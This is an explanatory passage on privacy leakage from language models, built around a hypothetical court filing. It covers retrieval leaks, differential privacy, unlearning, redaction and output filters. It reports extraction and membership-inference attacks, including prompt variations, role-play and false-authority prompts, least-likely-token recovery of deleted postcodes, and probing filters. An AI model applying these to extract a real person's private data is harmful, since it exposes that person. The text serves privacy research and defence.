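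Fine-tuning may recover little of a document seen only once in pretraining. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a single exposure made a typical 50-token passage only about three times as probable. Fine-tuning is more likely to expose text that was already close to being extractable, such as a passage with many copies. If the law firm tuned its model on other complaints from the same court, the stock clauses in Averill's complaint would become easier to predict, and the general shape of her story might too. Her address would become easier to predict only if the model had already stored it or another record contained it.

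### When the document is in the prompt

The law firm could get much the same service from a retrieval system, without training on the filings. The system searches a store of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt, much as a chatbot does when it searches the web.

Such a system can disclose Averill's fourth paragraph word for word even if the model has never trained on it. A client of the firm might ask about dismissals after a medical emergency, and the software might retrieve her filing because it fits the question. Models copy text from their prompts very reliably, as the experiment with the bank codes showed, so one copy of the document in the store is enough for this to happen.

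That experiment also suggests a way to tell the two kinds of leak apart. The firm can replace the diagnosis in the stored copy with an invented one and ask the same question again. If the model gives the invented diagnosis, it is reading the stored copy. If it still answers "epilepsy" after the firm removes the filing from the store, it has memorized the diagnosis, found it elsewhere or guessed it.

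To prevent leaks from the store, the firm can restrict which files each user's questions can search, or delete the filing. Like taking down a web page, these steps don't change a model that has already trained on the text.

A retrieval system can still lead to memorization if the firm later fine-tunes a model on its users' saved conversations. Every answer that quoted Averill's paragraph would add another copy to the training data. If the saved examples include the retrieved filing in the input, the model can mostly learn to copy from it, but if they keep only the question and the answer, the model has to learn to produce her paragraph from the question alone.

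## Limiting or removing the influence of one document

A developer can edit Ruth Averill's filing before training, limit how much any one text can affect the model during training, or try to remove the filing's influence afterwards. Apart from leaving the filing out, only differential privacy, which changes how training works, gives a mathematical guarantee about a single record's influence.

### What differential privacy guarantees

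Suppose a developer could train a model on a corpus D that contains the filing, and again on D′, the same corpus without it. Training involves random choices, so each corpus can lead to many different models. Differential privacy requires that the filing make little difference to how likely any of them is. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in one record and any set S of outcomes,

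P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually set δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of individuals in the data. A larger value would be dangerous because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

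The guarantee covers anything anyone later does with the model, as long as they don't go back to the training data. An outcome can therefore be the success of a whole attack, such as extracting Averill's address with 100,000 prompts. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If the attack has a one-in-a-million chance of success against a model trained without the filing, its chance against a model trained with the filing is at most 7.4 in a million plus δ.

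The same factor is less reassuring when the outcome was already fairly likely. If a model that never saw the filing would answer "epilepsy" 2 percent of the time, the guarantee allows a model trained on it to do so almost 15 percent of the time. For membership inference, an attack that wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members can correctly identify at most about 7.4 percent of members. The attack in the OLMo 2 experiment stayed below that limit on average, but it identified 52 percent of forum posts. Differential privacy at ε = 2 would rule out such a result from any attack, including future ones.

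The protection weakens quickly if the filing has copies. To compare a corpus containing ten copies with one containing none, one has to apply the inequality ten times, removing one copy each time, and the factors multiply:

| Copies of the filing | Largest factor at ε = 2 | Limit for a one-in-a-million outcome, leaving out δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
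| 3 | 403 | 403 in a million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | none |
| 10 | 485 million (e²⁰) | none |

From seven copies on, the calculated limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out. This makes deduplication especially important before private training.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard method is a modified form of the training step described earlier:

1. Draw each batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
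2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C, by scaling it down to that length: ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to the total for every weight. The noise comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σC.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights as usual.
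6. Keep a running total of the privacy loss over all steps, and stop before it exceeds the chosen ε and δ.

Clipping limits how far the filing can move the weights in one step, however unusual its text. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the filing contributed. The model can still learn grammar and common facts, because thousands of records in a batch push the weights in the same direction and add up, while the noise stays the same size. A detail found only in Averill's filing contributes at most one gradient of length C.

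The total in step 6 depends heavily on the random batches. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way, using a σ of 0.61. That is too little noise to hide a filing from someone who knows which batch it was in, since the filing's contribution could be more than one and a half times the noise in its direction. But each batch held about 518,000 sequences from a corpus of 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence entered about one batch in 25,000 and was used about four times on average over 100,000 steps. Accounting software combined the small privacy losses from all the steps into a total of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

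### What VaultGemma protects

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a document or a person. Averill's filing is just short enough to fit in one sequence. In that case, if an attack would essentially never produce her fourth paragraph from a model trained without the filing, its chance of producing it from VaultGemma would be at most about one in 9 billion (the value of δ), however many prompts it used.

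However, the training software packed documents together to fill sequences, and it could split the filing between two sequences. The whole filing would then have only the guarantee that applies to two copies. Sinha and colleagues also sampled more heavily from sources they considered better. Most sources contributed a document fewer than three times, but some could contribute the same document up to seven times, and each repeat counted as a separate sequence. A filing with only one copy in the source data could therefore have no useful guarantee for a one-in-a-million outcome.

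The guarantee covers the worst case, and the model did better in practice. Sinha and colleagues ran the standard extraction test, with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, on about a million samples from the training data. They found no exact matches and none within an edit distance of 10 percent, which means the true rate is probably below 3 in a million. Every earlier and later Gemma model trained without differential privacy had a detectable rate. But Averill can conclude less from this result than from the guarantee, because ordinary models also rarely reproduce text they saw once, and the test did not separate text seen once from passages with many copies.

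Differential privacy greatly reduced VaultGemma's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent, while Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy, scored 39.8 percent. On HellaSwag, the multiple-choice test of passage endings, the scores were 39.1 and 61.0 percent. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

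Private training reduces factual accuracy because it treats Averill's diagnosis the same way as a rare fact that people would want a model to know. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims in encyclopedia articles that several models wrote on scientific topics. About 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1 percent, even though its training data were older than the articles. VaultGemma made false statements about what it had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. Private training therefore makes a model less likely to disclose Averill's real diagnosis but does not prevent it from inventing one.

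In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 epochs. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared only once per epoch. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch to be learned, and at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them. These results probably overstate how much differential privacy would hinder learning in pretraining, because the data set was tiny, so the added noise was large relative to what the examples had in common.

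Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in 2026. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) calls it unlikely that developers of mainstream models will adopt the method, citing reduced accuracy, limits on model size and high training costs.

### Protecting a user in fine-tuning

Private fine-tuning costs less, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. If a model learned something about Averill in ordinary pretraining, adding noise during fine-tuning does not remove it. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

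Private fine-tuning also tends to produce lower-quality models than ordinary fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on articles about AI products that were newer than its pretraining data. Ordinary tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. After private tuning with ε = 8, the share was 31.6 percent, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful about the new topics. Wu (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, describes the gap in quality as still substantial, even with methods such as LoRA.

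The choice of record matters even more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Suppose a chatbot provider tunes a model on 200 of Averill's chats, with ε = 2 for each chat. The combined limit for all of them is e⁴⁰⁰, which is no protection. User-level differential privacy instead treats everything from one user as a single record, so ε = 2 covers all 200 chats together. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) study this approach in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*.

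A developer can build such a guarantee by drawing either individual examples or whole users at random for each batch. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* reports that drawing users works significantly better when the guarantee must be strong or the computing budget is large. It also works better when each user's examples are varied. But a user-level guarantee covers only what Averill contributed, and any chats in which her sister discusses the seizure from another account belong to a different record.

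### Unlearning after training

Most models have no such guarantee, so a developer who receives a deletion request has to work with a finished model. The goal of machine unlearning is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the filing. Retraining from scratch without the filing would achieve this, but at enormous cost for one page. Most methods therefore fine-tune the existing model to predict the unwanted text worse while preserving everything else. In a common version, the developer minimizes

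−loss(text to forget) + λ · loss(text to keep)

where λ sets how much weight to give to preserving other text.

Wei and colleagues used the largest Hubble model to test whether such methods can remove selected texts precisely. They chose book passages and biographies that had appeared 256 times in training, marked half for removal and tried to preserve the other half. Ideally, the model would then perform on the half marked for removal like the standard model, which never trained on the inserted texts, and would otherwise be unchanged. None of the three methods achieved this, even after the researchers searched many settings. All three also made the model worse on the texts it was supposed to keep and on similar texts it had never seen. Similarly, a developer trying to remove Averill's filing could make the model worse at other employment complaints.

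Unlearning can also stop a model from reciting a passage after the tested prompt but not after similar ones. Huang and colleagues took passages that GPT-Neo 125M could recite and applied three unlearning methods. They then tried about 1,000 variations of each original prompt, made by moving its start or end or replacing a word with a similar one. After two of the methods, gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the original prompts still extracted 22 percent of the passages in full, and the variations raised this to 56 percent. The third method, pruning individual neurons, resisted extraction better but often left the model producing repetitive text. Some of the increase comes from having 1,000 attempts instead of one, and some of the new prompts included up to 20 tokens of the text being extracted. The experiment still shows that blocking a passage after one prompt does not remove it from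 the model.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with facts in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried four methods to make it forget two of those authors. Three of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure. The researchers then had another language model write and refine prompts in eight styles, such as role play and false claims of authority. A judge model found leaked information in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of the responses, close to the 87.5 percent for the model without unlearning.

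These figures may overstate how much real knowledge the attacks recovered. In response to a prompt that claimed an academic purpose, one model answered that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. Running the same attacks on a model that had never trained on these authors would show how many answers were guesses. The judge also counted a response as a leak if it scored above just 0.2 out of 1. A person checked ten responses and found that the judge was wrong about three, including two false answers it had counted as leaks.

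Random codes give stronger evidence because they are hard to guess by luck. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on the invented details of 400 people, including six-character postcodes, and then applied several unlearning methods. After one of these methods, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the method had also pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking. The researchers recovered up to 97 percent of the deleted postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each position, which requires access to the model's token probabilities.

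Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often still work it out from related facts. If a model forgot Averill's diagnosis but still knew which medication she took, a user could infer the diagnosis by asking what the medication treats.

Ha and colleagues propose overwriting a detail instead of erasing it. Their method, Whiteout, fine-tunes the model on about ten examples that give a person a false birthday, email address or home address. In tests on seven models, it kept them from revealing the true value and withstood prompt-based and weight-based attacks. But if the model never learned Averill's address, overwriting it only adds a false statement about her. The method also does not cover diagnoses, and replacing "epilepsy" with another illness could harm her in a new way.

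### Verifying that a barely memorized document is gone

All these unlearning experiments began with text or facts that the model had learned well, so the researchers could measure a clear loss of memory. A singleton may leave almost nothing in the model to remove. If a model couldn't reproduce Averill's paragraph before unlearning, its failure to do so afterwards is no evidence that unlearning removed it.

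A test based on loss is more sensitive, but the expected change is tiny. In the OLMo 2 experiment, one exposure lowered a document's loss by an average of 0.022 per token. If the filing had the same effect, correct unlearning would raise its loss by 0.022 per token and no more. The developer cannot directly determine the target loss, because it depends on how a model trained without the filing would have behaved. Even with a nearly perfect reference model, random variation between training runs can hide so small a difference, so loss cannot reliably show whether a particular document has been unlearned.

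If the developer raises the loss on the filing too far, the filing becomes much less probable than similar complaints. Someone could then infer that the model was trained to avoid it and that it was therefore once in the training data. Unlearning could thus make Averill's membership easier to detect than the original exposure did.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a provider could offer someone who requested deletion. They calculate how much less probable the unlearned model finds a text than the original model did, averaged over its tokens:

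G = average of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

The provider can show that deletion had an effect if G is clearly higher for the deleted data than for the rest. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods and found that none met all four of their criteria: allowing the provider to show this effect, forgetting the chosen data, preserving other knowledge, and not revealing to outsiders what had been deleted.

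For methods that leave too small a gap, they propose further training until G reaches about 6 for the deleted data. This makes each token about 400 times less probable on average, whereas one exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment made each token only about 2 percent more probable. A gap that large would show that the provider had done something to Averill's filing, but not that the model now behaved as if it had never seen the filing. Only the provider has both models, so it also calculates G itself.

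To hide the gap from users, Tiwary and colleagues generate answers with the original model and reject any to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. The weights trained on the filing therefore stay in use, with their output filtered.

It is easier to verify that the next model never trains on the filing, because an auditor can search the training corpus for the filing and its near-duplicates instead of trying to detect a tiny change in billions of weights.

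### Redaction, skipped tokens and output filters

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive details before training. It suits a singleton well because a model cannot learn Averill's address from a filing that no longer contains it, however many epochs follow. Software can find email addresses and phone numbers by their format, but a sentence about a woman losing consciousness at a press has no such format. Removing her name breaks the most direct link to her, although the employer, date and job title might still identify her. The model could also still learn the redacted details from any unredacted copy elsewhere in the corpus. Developers who know which filing is sensitive can place it early in training or dilute it in a larger corpus, but they can simply redact it instead.

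Goldfish loss, the method used for Apertus, leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation. It chooses each one based on the few tokens before it, so it skips the same ones in every exact copy. Suppose it skips 12 of the 50 tokens in Averill's paragraph, and the model would guess each of these with a probability of one fifth. Even if the model learned the other 38 perfectly, it would give the whole paragraph a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

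Skipping tokens during training helps most with text that a model sees many times. A paragraph seen once is usually far too improbable to extract. If the software skips about a quarter of tokens, the model still has a three-in-four chance of training on any particular token of the diagnosis. The remaining tokens can also reveal that the document was in the training data. Altered copies weaken the method further, because changing a word can change which later tokens the software skips.

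An output filter blocks answers that match training text, without changing the model. It can stop a word-for-word copy of Averill's paragraph if its index includes the filing. It won't stop a reworded version or the sentence "Ruth Averill has epilepsy", and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. A filter for her name would also block answers about every other Ruth Averill.

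A filter that blocks only training text can reveal whether a document was in the training data. Someone with a copy of Averill's filing could paste in a distinctive paragraph and ask the chatbot to repeat it. If the chatbot refuses but repeats similar paragraphs from other filings, that is strong evidence that Averill's filing was in the training data, even if the model memorized none of it.
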